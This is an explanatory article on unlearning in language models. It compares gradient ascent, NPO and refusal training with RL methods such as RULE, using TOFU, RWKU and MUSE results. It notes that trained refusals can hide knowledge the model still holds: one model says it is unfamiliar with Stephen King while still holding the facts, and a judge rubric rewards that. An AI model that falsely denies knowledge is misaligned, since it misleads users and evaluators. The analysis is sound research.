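# Unlearning knowledge with on-policy reinforcement learning, compared with training a model to refuse

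## What do erasing and refusing mean, and how does on-policy reinforcement learning work?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The target is the person, work or body of facts that the model should forget. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the demand comes mostly from privacy law and copyright disputes. A model may have absorbed someone's personal details or a whole series of novels, and training a new model without them costs too much to do on request. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons. Most methods up to 2024 trained the model on a fixed set of texts. Since 2025 several groups have instead used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just generated and a scoring rule determines which of them to reinforce. Some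 of these methods reward refusals, while others reward any answer that leaves out the target knowledge. It is still an open question whether either kind removes knowledge from the model or only stops the model from stating it.

Three models asked to name Stephen King's first published novel could all fail to answer *Carrie* (1974), for different reasons. The first was trained on nothing about King, and may answer that it does not know or give another title with full confidence. The second learned the answer but replies that it cannot help with questions about King. The third also learned the answer but responds by discussing the market for horror fiction in the 1970s.

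The goal of erasure is to make a model that learned the answer behave as if it never had, however people question or retrain it. Suppression is weaker, requiring only that the model not state the target knowledge in ordinary use, though it may still hold it. A suppressed model might decline to answer or change the subject. Refusal is narrower still because it describes a reply, not a model. It covers any reply that declines the question or claims not to know, so changing the subject doesn't count. A refusal also doesn't prove that a model is suppressing knowledge, since "I don't know" is true of a model that never read about King.

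So the wording of one reply cannot show which model produced it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) raised this difficulty in *TOFU*, a benchmark for unlearning: if a model always abstains when asked about a person, how can anyone know that the information is gone? Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, that "refusal alone does not establish removal". To tell the models apart, a tester has to test the same fact in other ways, such as asking in French, offering four titles to choose from, or supplying a sentence about King with the title left blank. The model that never learned the answer can only guess each time.

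### The standard of a model that never learned

The formal definition of erasure rests on a comparison with retraining. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set (the material to forget) and $D \setminus D_f$ the retain set (everything else). Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact when

$$\mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}(D),\,D_f\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ \mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f).$$

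The left side is the unlearned model, and the right side is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The $d$ over the equals sign means equality in distribution. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so retraining twice gives slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the distributions of possible results. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

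Nobody can check this directly for a large model because retraining costs too much, which is why people want unlearning. The forget set is also hard to identify. Text about King appears in reviews, film listings, interviews and fan pages, and a model could have learned about *Carrie* from any of them. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding every relevant training text to finding a needle in a haystack. Maini and colleagues ask what it would even mean to forget a former president or a global pop star. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adopt the retraining definition but test with held-out questions instead, because outsiders can't access a deployed model's training corpus.

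One way around the problem is to train the model on invented facts first. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Since no other text mentions these authors, the forget set is complete, and training a second copy without some of them takes little compute. The two models are then compared on the truth ratio, which for each forget question divides the average probability the model gives to several false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, with an adjustment for length. A model that learned the fact tends to have a low ratio. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the copy that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and its p-value serves as the measure of forgetting. A high p-value means that the test found no significant difference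 between the two models. That is good evidence that they match, but only on this ratio and these questions.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and supervised refusal

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the common methods, runs ordinary training backwards. A language model learns by lowering a loss, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the training text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the text to forget. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* and tried it on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than average text it had never seen. General ability suffered little in their tests and rose on one benchmark. Later results were worse.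 On TOFU, which uses invented authors, Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the data, including one answer that ended in "running running running". According to the review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), gradient ascent and its close relatives stay below a p-value of 0.1 on TOFU at every size of forget set.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the collapse to the loss itself. The logarithm of a probability has no floor, so gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on an answer that the model has already stopped giving, and the push damages everything else. Their remedy, NPO, starts from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and keeps only the rejected half. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

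$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model. The two are equal at the start of training, so the weight is 1, and it falls gradually as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the setting used in *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the weight is about 0.89 for an answer that has become ten times less likely and about 0.22 for one that has become a billion times less likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the model's distance from its starting point grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO combined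 with ordinary training on the retain set exceeded a p-value of 0.05, while every older method they tried stayed below it.

Supervised refusal training instead trains the model to give a particular response. The trainer collects questions about the target, replaces each answer with a sentence such as "I do not know the answer", and trains the model on the result in the ordinary way, usually alongside correct answers about other subjects. Maini and colleagues used a hundred wordings of the sentence. In an early version of the method, *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (2023), correct answers to questions about the target fell from 74% to zero, and the model gave the trained refusal 85% of the time. It also refused 16% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering. With two other wordings of the refusal, that figure fell to 11 or 12%, so the rate of unwanted refusals depends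 partly on the wording.

A more basic objection to stock refusals is that they don't imitate a retrained model, which would not treat the question as special and would often answer it fluently but wrongly. The output of NPO with retain training looked more like that, with the usual sentence pattern but the wrong facts. Zhang and colleagues grant that stock refusals may be enough if the only aim is to keep certain content out of the model's answers.

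### One training step, from sampled answers to an update

Reinforcement learning was used for unlearning before the current methods appeared. *Quark* (2022) targeted habits more than facts. In one of its examples, a model writes that the same army officer was promoted to lieutenant colonel in every year from 1951 to 1963; after training, it mentions the promotion once and stops. DeMem (Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad, 2023) applied the approach to memorised text. As Zaradoukas and colleagues describe it, DeMem rewards continuations that differ from the original wording, which pushes the model towards paraphrase. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so this guards against copying but doesn't remove the facts.

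The newer work mostly builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model rather than a fixed collection or an earlier version.

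A step begins with a prompt and a group of $G$ sampled answers, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. In mathematics the rule checks whether the final number is right. In unlearning it might check whether the answer is a refusal, or whether any word from a forbidden list appears in it. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

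$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is the question about King's first novel, the rule rewards refusals, and the group has eight rollouts. One rollout declines and earns 1, and the other seven say *Carrie* and earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The refusal has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others has −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the whole refusal more likely and each of the seven *Carrie* answers somewhat less likely. If four of the eight had declined, each refusal would have had an advantage of +1 and each *Carrie* answer −1, so a success gets a larger push when it is rare.

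If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This makes rare refusals hard to reinforce. If a model declines the King question once in a hundred tries, a group of eight will contain at least one refusal only about 8% of the time. With the 64 samples per question that DeepSeek used, the chance rises to about 47%. Some later versions of the algorithm, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This saves computation but doesn't produce any refusals, so methods that reward refusing often begin with a warm start, a short supervised stage that makes the desired kind of answer likely enough to appear in the samples.

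The update itself maximises an objective built from one term for each token $t$ of each rollout $i$:

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,K_{i,t}$$

The algorithm averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The clip limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. With ε at 0.2, a token in the refusal stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in one of the *Carrie* answers stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. To move further, the algorithm has to draw new samples from the updated model. The clip takes effect when trainers reuse a batch for several updates. DeepSeek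 made a single update per batch in its mathematics run, so the ratio was 1 at the moment of the update and the clip had no effect.

The last term is the KL penalty, which holds the model close to a reference model, often the one from which training began. For each token the algorithm estimates the gap as

$$K_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

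where both probabilities refer to that token after the text before it. The estimate is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model gives it, the estimate is about 0.19. DeepSeek set the coefficient β to 0.04. In unlearning the penalty pulls in two directions. It protects knowledge that should survive, but if the reference is the original model, it also draws the policy back towards a model that says *Carrie*. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty altogether so that the model explores more freely, a choice that is easier to defend in mathematics than in a task where half the aim is to leave other knowledge alone.

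### How this differs from training on fixed texts

Supervised refusal training and GRPO can push a model towards the same sentence, but they differ in where the training texts come from and how much weight each text gets. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, which multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient. In supervised training, the texts come from a fixed set and the coefficient is always 1, so the model moves towards whatever the trainer wrote. In GRPO, the current model generates the texts and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative.

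With on-policy reinforcement learning, the trainer doesn't need to write the ideal answer to a question about King, only a rule that recognises an acceptable one. The samples also show what the model is currently getting wrong. If it has begun to refuse questions about other novelists, those refusals appear among the rollouts, and the rule can give them a lower reward before they become habitual. Training on a fixed set of refusals doesn't correct such mistakes, which helps explain the spillover in *Knowledge Sanitization*. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by rewarding the model for refusing questions on one side of a boundary and answering those on the other. Zaradoukas and colleagues instead reward answers that avoid a list of words connected with the target.

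The mathematics experiments give some support for using fresh samples. DeepSeek compared two versions of a method that trains only on correct answers, one drawing the answers from the initial model and the other from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

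In the same work, the most common of several sampled answers was right more often after reinforcement learning, but the chance that at least one of them was right did not improve. The developers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not added to its basic abilities. If unlearning works the same way, training could make *Carrie* a less likely answer and a refusal a more likely one without changing what the model knows. The parallel is loose, since one task makes right answers more likely and the other makes them less likely, but it is a reason not to assume that rewarding a model for withholding an answer erases the knowledge behind it.

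### What RWKU and MUSE measure

Most of the figures in this line of work come from two benchmarks. One of them, RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), targets knowledge about 200 famous people, including Stephen King. The unlearning method is given only the person's name and the model, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues wrote 13,131 probes of the target knowledge, keeping only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly beforehand. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences and 2,879 are plain questions. The other 6,984 are adversarial questions, which may use another language, assign the model a role, offer multiple choice, or describe the person and request the name. Another 11,379 neighbour probes test closely related knowledge that should survive. For example, a model that has forgotten King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but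 it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer appears, in the same order, in the model's reply. Recall on the target probes is the forget score (lower is better), and recall on the neighbour probes is the retain score (higher is better). Because ROUGE-L recall only measures overlap with the reference answer, a refusal, a wrong title and a general discussion of horror fiction all score close to zero on the King question. A low forget score alone therefore cannot distinguish erasure from suppression.

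Jin and colleagues' results with Llama 3 8B show the problem. Their baselines included gradient ascent, NPO and supervised refusal training, each applied to all the model's weights. Another baseline used only an instruction in the prompt, telling the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person.

| Method | Target: fill-in | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Neighbours: fill-in | Neighbours: questions |
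|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| Supervised refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 86.9 | 45.6 |
| Instruction only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 65.0 | 46.5 |

Refusal training beats gradient ascent and NPO on plain questions but is by far the worst of the methods on sentences with a blank. The model had learned to decline questions, and a sentence with a blank did not resemble a question closely enough to trigger a refusal. It still completed most of these sentences correctly, which proves that it held the knowledge. It also lost nearly half its score on questions about neighbouring subjects. The lowest forget scores in the table, in the last row, come from a model whose weights were unchanged. On the smaller Phi-3 model, refusal training barely moved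 the question score, from 47.4 to 46.6, so whether it even suppresses answers depends on the model.

RWKU has no retrained model to compare with, since nobody can remove King from Llama's training data, but MUSE does. Lee and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on BBC news articles or Harry Potter material that the starting models had not seen, and trained reference copies without the forget set. The benchmark has six criteria. Three concern the owner of the data, who wants the model not to reproduce passages word for word, answer questions about them, or reveal that they were in its training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to keep its performance on the retain set, even with larger forget sets and after repeated unlearning requests.

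The reference models, which never saw the material to forget, still score well above zero. On questions about the news articles to forget, the original model scores 63.9 and the reference model scores 33.1. ROUGE gives credit for shared words, and a sensible guess often shares some with the correct answer. On the Harry Potter books, the scores are 59.4 and 28.9. There the reference model had also trained on the retain set, which consists of articles from a fan encyclopedia, so it could have learned much of the plot from them. A forget score far below the reference is therefore no better than one that matches it, and may be a sign of damage. In both collections, gradient ascent and NPO without any protection for the retain set scored 0 on the material to keep as well as the material to forget.

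A similar test checks for traces of the training data. It measures how well an outsider can use the model's loss to tell forgotten passages from passages the model never saw, and compares the result with the reference model's, so zero is ideal. An abnormally low or high loss gives the forgotten passages away. On the news articles, the original model scored −99.8, and NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set overshot to 105.8. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2, but the resulting model could no longer answer questions about anything it was supposed to keep.

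## How does a model learn where to refuse?

In the RWKU results, supervised refusal training taught the model to refuse, but did not reliably teach it which questions to refuse. The model still filled in blanks about the target and did badly on neighbouring subjects. RULE (Reinforcement Unlearning) also has the model refuse, but uses reinforcement learning to teach it which questions to decline and which to answer. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind NPO, call this refusal-boundary optimisation and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

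They define the ideal model as one whose probability of refusing approaches 1 on questions about the target, and whose probability of giving an informative answer approaches 1 on all other questions. A warm start first teaches the model to refuse, and on-policy reinforcement learning then teaches it when not to refuse.

### The warm start and the boundary set

For each famous person in RWKU, Zhang and colleagues take 300 questions, pair each with a refusal, and train Llama 3 8B on the pairs for two passes. The refusals come from TOFU's hundred stock sentences, but GPT-4o-mini first adds the person's name. "I'm not certain about that" becomes "I'm not certain about Stephen King", which connects the refusal with that person rather than with questions in general. Training takes about two minutes per person on four A100 processors.

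This stage mainly puts refusals among the samples, and it is a weak unlearning method on its own. The forget score, averaged over RWKU's three kinds of probe, falls from 76.9 to 57.1, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences it falls only from 85.6 to 77.1. The retain score drops from 87.6 to 77.4 because the training examples are all refusals, with no questions the model should answer.

The boundary set supplies those questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each question about the target to be about another well-known person, keeping the style, structure and length, and gives an accurate answer. A question about Stephen King's first published novel might become one about J.K. Rowling's. The two differ only in the name, so a model that has to refuse one and answer the other must tell them apart by who they are about rather than by their wording or general subject.

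Making the set this way is practical because it doesn't require the original training data. But swapping the name only produces the same kinds of questions about other people, while RWKU's neighbour probes also cover facts closer to the target, such as who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. A model can be trained on any number of questions about Rowling that don't include one like that, which may be part of why RULE still loses neighbouring knowledge.

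The reinforcement stage also uses a wider range of prompts about the target, with 162 plain questions and 162 fill-in-the-blank sentences for each person. The model therefore practices declining fill-in-the-blank prompts, which supervised refusal training had missed.

### A reward with two branches

The reward depends on which set the prompt comes from:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[y\in\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{refuse}}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k(x)\subset y], & x\in D_f\\[4pt] \beta\,\mathbb{1}[y\notin\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{refuse}}]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(y,y^{\mathrm{gold}})>\tau], & x\in\tilde D_r\end{cases}$$

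Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's reply, $D_f$ the forget set and $\tilde D_r$ the boundary set. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Both α and β are 0.5, so every reply earns 0, 0.5 or 1.

On a question about King, a reply earns half the reward if it contains a phrase from $\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{refuse}}$, a long list that includes "don't know", "not familiar" and "can't provide". Zhang and colleagues report that checking replies against the list gave the same result as human judgement in more than 95% of the replies they checked. The phrases are all English, so a refusal in French would earn nothing from this part of the reward.

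A reply earns the other half of the reward if it contains $k(x)$, the name of the target. This is meant to make the model identify what it is refusing to discuss. "I don't know" earns 0.5, and "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" earns 1. The term doesn't depend on the rest of the reply, so a correct answer earns 0.5 if it mentions King by name. Neither term checks whether the reply mentions *Carrie*.

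On a boundary question, the model gets half the reward for not refusing and the other half if its reply overlaps enough with a reference answer that the original model wrote. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep answering as it did before, even where it was wrong. This fits the goal of unlearning, which is supposed to leave other knowledge unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tried three algorithms for turning these rewards into updates. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains an additional network to predict rewards and computes advantages from its predictions. GRPO drops that network and compares each reply with the others for the same prompt. Reinforce++ also does without the network, but normalises over the whole batch of prompts. If all eight replies to a prompt earn 0, they provide no signal under GRPO. Under Reinforce++ they can still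 have negative advantages, because replies to other prompts did better, and this may be why it pushes the model harder than GRPO does.

All three include a KL penalty, and RULE measures it from the warm-started model instead of the original one. The penalty therefore protects the new refusals, along with any unwanted ones that came with them. Its coefficient is 0.01, a quarter of DeepSeek's. The stage runs for 20 steps, which takes about 28 minutes per person on four A100s.

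### Results on RWKU and MUSE

Zhang and colleagues compared RULE with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. The forget and retain columns give ROUGE-L scores, and the last column gives a rating of the replies to questions about the target.

| Llama 3 8B | Forget: fill-in | Forget: questions | Forget: adversarial | Forget: average | Retain: average | Naturalness |
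|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| SimNPO | 42.1 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
| RULE, warm start only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE with PPO | 30.7 | 15.3 | 36.0 | 27.4 | 73.9 | 86.0 |
| RULE with GRPO | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
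| RULE with Reinforce++ | 20.2 | 12.6 | 35.0 | 22.6 | 64.2 | 81.6 |

The reinforcement stage largely fixes the weakness on fill-in-the-blank sentences, where GRPO lowers the score from 77.1 to 28.0. It does less well on adversarial questions, where GRPO's 38.3 is slightly worse than plain NPO's 35.3. Even Reinforce++ only matches NPO there, so RULE's advantage lies in the formats it was trained on.

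Zhang and colleagues introduce the reinforcement stage because the warm-started model refuses too much, yet the retain score falls further during it, from 77.4 to 73.7 with GRPO. On plain questions about neighbouring subjects, the retain score hardly changes (71.6 before, 71.3 after), while the forget score on plain questions drops from 43.0 to 16.8. So the boundary set seems to have stopped refusals from spreading to more of the plain questions about neighbouring subjects, but it didn't reverse the drop caused by the warm start.

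The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 17.5 points in forgetting (17.4 in the NeurIPS abstract) and 16.3 in naturalness, but these gains come from different versions of RULE. The Reinforce++ version beats SimNPO by 17.5 points on the forget score but is 12.3 points worse on the retain score, and the naturalness gain comes from the GRPO version. The title also claims "Forget-retain Pareto Optimality", which means that no competing method does better on one score without doing worse on the other. This is true of RULE with PPO among the methods in the table, but it is also true of SimNPO, which retains more than any version of RULE after reinforcement learning. A fairer description is that RULE with PPO or GRPO scores about three points lower than SimNPO on retention and more than twelve points higher on forgetting.

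RULE did this with about 12% of the forget set and 8% of the retain set by token count, whereas the baselines used all of the forget set. General ability did not fall, so the damage is concentrated near the target. Scores for reasoning and factual knowledge rose by about a point, and a truthfulness score rose from 36.4 to 50.5, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model more readily admitting ignorance.

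The evidence from other models is weaker. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO reached a forget score of 33.9 and a retain score of 68.9. But the figures given for the original model, the baselines and the warm start are identical to those for Llama 3, so there is nothing reliable to compare the GRPO result with.

On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, GRPO reduced word-for-word recall to 0 and the score on questions about the novels to 0.9. The benchmark's reference model, which wasn't trained on the novels, scores 28.9 on such questions. RULE's model behaves differently because it declines to answer where the reference model would guess or use what it had learned from other sources. RULE's retain score is 55.6, compared with 55.2 listed for the original model, but this may not establish that nothing was lost, because the original model's scores may have come from the wrong collection. The same row lists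 the original model's score on questions about the forgotten material as 63.9, which is the benchmark's figure for the news articles, while its figure for the novels is 59.4.

### Training with a part left out

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributes.

| Version (GRPO) | Forget | Naturalness | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
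| No warm start | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Instruction to refuse instead of warm start | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Boundary set replaced | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

Without the warm start, the model barely changes, because Llama almost never refuses to discuss King to begin with. The reward may make this worse. Until the model produces a refusal, the only credit it can get on a King question is the half given for naming him, which an ordinary answer can earn.

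An instruction can produce refusals without any supervised training. In the third version, a message told the model to decline questions about the target while it generated samples, and the model was then updated on those samples with the message removed from the prompt. This partly worked, but the model forgot less and retained less than with the full method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusals appeared arbitrary without the instruction that had prompted them. Because the samples came from the model with the instruction, rather than from the policy being trained, this version was not fully on-policy.

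The last version replaced the boundary set with questions about a different RWKU target, which the model was supposed to keep answering. This model reached the lowest forget score of the four but lost almost everything else. A model that has stopped answering questions properly can easily get a low forget score. The result also indicates that including some other questions in training isn't enough, and that close counterparts to the forget questions matter.

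This collapse, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as universal refusal, probably involved at least some broken text. A model that politely refused everything should have scored well for naturalness on questions about the target, as the warm-started model did with 73.4. The replaced version scored only 25.4, lower than the 40.7 for gradient ascent, which produced gibberish in the paper's examples.

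### Why refusals score well on naturalness

To measure naturalness, an automated judge rates each reply to a question about the target from 1 to 5 on readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. The judge's instructions include the rule that the model is not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King. For helpfulness, they give a reply that openly states this restriction as the example of a 5, and list "I don't know" and vague or irrelevant replies as examples of a 1.

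This explains most of RULE's lead. The original model already scores 94.0 for readability and 91.5 for truthfulness, but only 26.4 for helpfulness, because it reveals the answer. With GRPO, helpfulness rises to 71.9 and the other two scores change by about five points or less. The rubric gives higher scores to refusals that name their subject, and half the training reward on these questions is for naming it, so the measure partly tests whether the model learned to do what it was rewarded for.

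A model that had never read about King would score badly. A guessed title would be fluent but wrong, so it would score low on truthfulness, and an honest "I don't know" would score 1 for helpfulness. But when RULE's model was asked about King's childhood, it said it was not familiar with him and received full marks on all three ratings. That statement is false if the knowledge is still in the model. The score is useful to a developer who wants readable refusals in a product, and it exposes the broken text that gradient ascent and NPO often produce, but it doesn't measure whether the knowledge has been erased.

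### A bound on refusal errors

The appendix offers a theorem to explain why RULE should generalise better than supervised refusal training. It concerns the sum of two error rates:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim P_f}[\pi(x)\neq \text{refusal}]+\Pr_{x\sim P_r}[\pi(x)=\text{refusal}]$$

These are the chance of failing to refuse a question about the target and the chance of refusing one that the model should answer. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on this sum for each method:

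$$\text{supervised: } 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_f}}+\Delta_f+1 \qquad\qquad \text{RULE: } 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_f+KmH}}+\Delta_f+\epsilon$$

$C$ measures how flexible the class of models is, $n_f$ is the amount of forget data, and $\Delta_f$ is the error on questions about the target that training didn't cover. RULE adds $K$ updates on $m$ boundary prompts with replies of length $H$, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the product $KmH$ grows. RULE's limit is lower whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1.

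Most of that advantage comes from the 1 in the supervised limit, which represents the worst case, where a model trained only on refusals refuses everything. Supervised refusal training usually mixes in ordinary answers, so that assumption usually doesn't apply. A lower upper limit on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself is lower, which is the theorem's conclusion. $\Delta_f$ is the same for both methods, so the argument gives no reason to expect RULE to do better on unfamiliar questions about the target, the kind of generalisation the experiments emphasise.

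The theorem covers only which questions a model refuses, not whether it has forgotten the answers. A model that remembered everything about King would have zero error if it declined every question about him and answered all others.

### Reusing the hard questions

In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that during RULE's training, the model soon handled many prompts well in every rollout. GRPO's advantages then vanished for those prompts, and further sampling taught the model little. The model kept answering other prompts poorly throughout training, but the algorithm used those replies once and discarded them. ReRULE, their extension of RULE, stores these low-reward groups of replies and trains on them again.

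Examples from the Harry Potter task show why it is hard to learn where to refuse. The model should refuse to say how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts, but it should name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. Both questions concern the same fictional world, but MUSE puts the novels in the forget set and a fan encyclopedia in the retain set. The model therefore has to refuse some questions about a subject and answer others, and no single name determines which questions it should refuse.

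ReRULE stores a group when its average reward is below a threshold, normally 0.4. Suppose two of eight rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so ReRULE stores the group, and the two successes have advantages of about +1.73 each. Once enough groups have accumulated, each training step also includes an update on stored groups. This makes training partly off-policy, because an older version of the model wrote the stored replies. ReRULE therefore weights each reply by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled, with limits on extreme values. Groups in which all rollouts earned 0 also fall below the threshold, but replaying them adds nothing because their advantages are zero.

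On MUSE-Books, the retain score rose from 46.3 with RULE to 56.2 with ReRULE, and the forget scores stayed the same. Storing random groups instead of hard ones brought the retain score back to 46.3, which is good evidence that the choice of hard groups matters and not just the extra updates. A looser threshold of 0.6 gave a retain score of 52.3. ReRULE added little training time, about 5 to 11% by Pang and colleagues' count. On RWKU, training took 22.3 hours instead of 21.2.

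The size of the improvement depends on which RULE result is used as the baseline. The original RULE paper reported a retain score of 55.6 on MUSE-Books, only 0.6 below ReRULE's. *Replay What Matters* shares three authors with that paper but does not explain why RULE does so much worse in the new run. On RWKU, the gains were modest. The forget score improved from 27.7 to 24.2 and the retain score from 73.7 to 74.1, while naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1.

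Pang and colleagues also tested both methods on the easiest version of TOFU, where the model has to forget 1% of the invented authors. Replay made no difference to forgetting there. Both methods reached a p-value of 0.165 on the truth-ratio test, so neither differed significantly on that test from a model retrained without those authors. But their answers to the forget questions did differ. The retrained model's ROUGE-L score was 0.41 and RULE's was 0.13, as expected if the retrained model guesses and the RULE model refuses.

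### Questions about pictures

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, apply the approach to models that take images as well as text. A typical prompt shows a face and asks for a private detail about the person. Their main benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, uses invented people, so the researchers first train the model on these people's profiles to give it knowledge to unlearn.

ASRU changes the warm start. Instead of training on written refusals, it alters the model's activations, the internal values that pass from one layer to the next. Guang and colleagues record the average activation at layer 17 for questions about people the model should forget, and again for private questions about synthetic faces it has never seen. The difference serves as a direction from knowing to not knowing:

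$$v=\bar a_{\text{unseen}}-\bar a_{\text{forget}}$$

They then adjust a single weight matrix so that the activations for forget questions shift by a multiple of $v$ while those for retained questions stay the same. This is appealing for unlearning because it imitates how the model already responds to questions about people it has no knowledge of.

The effect on behaviour is small at first. In tests on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the adjusted model refused in 5 to 8% of rollouts. That may be enough for GRPO, because a group of eight rollouts then has a 34 to 49% chance of containing at least one refusal.

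The boundary set consists of real examples from the retain set that resemble the forget questions, and the reward has more grades than RULE's.

| Reward | Question to forget | Boundary question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Correct answer |
| 0.5 | Slight overlap with the correct answer | Close to the correct answer |
| 0.1 | Anything else | Anything else |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refusal |

Unlike RULE's reward, this one checks for the correct answer before it checks for a refusal, so a reply that matches the answer gets no reward. It also gives no bonus for naming the person.

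On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, ASRU reduced accuracy on classification questions about the people to forget from 55.0% to 30.8%, and the ROUGE-L score of written answers about them from 0.600 to 0.398. The best older method reached 43.2% and 0.537. ASRU's one-third reduction in the written score is still modest compared with RULE's effect on text. On retained people, the written score fell only from 0.570 to 0.540. The automated judge rated how well ASRU's refusals fit the question at 2.98 out of 5, and rated every older method below 1. With Claude 4.5 as the judge, ASRU's rating was 1.30, which was still the highest.

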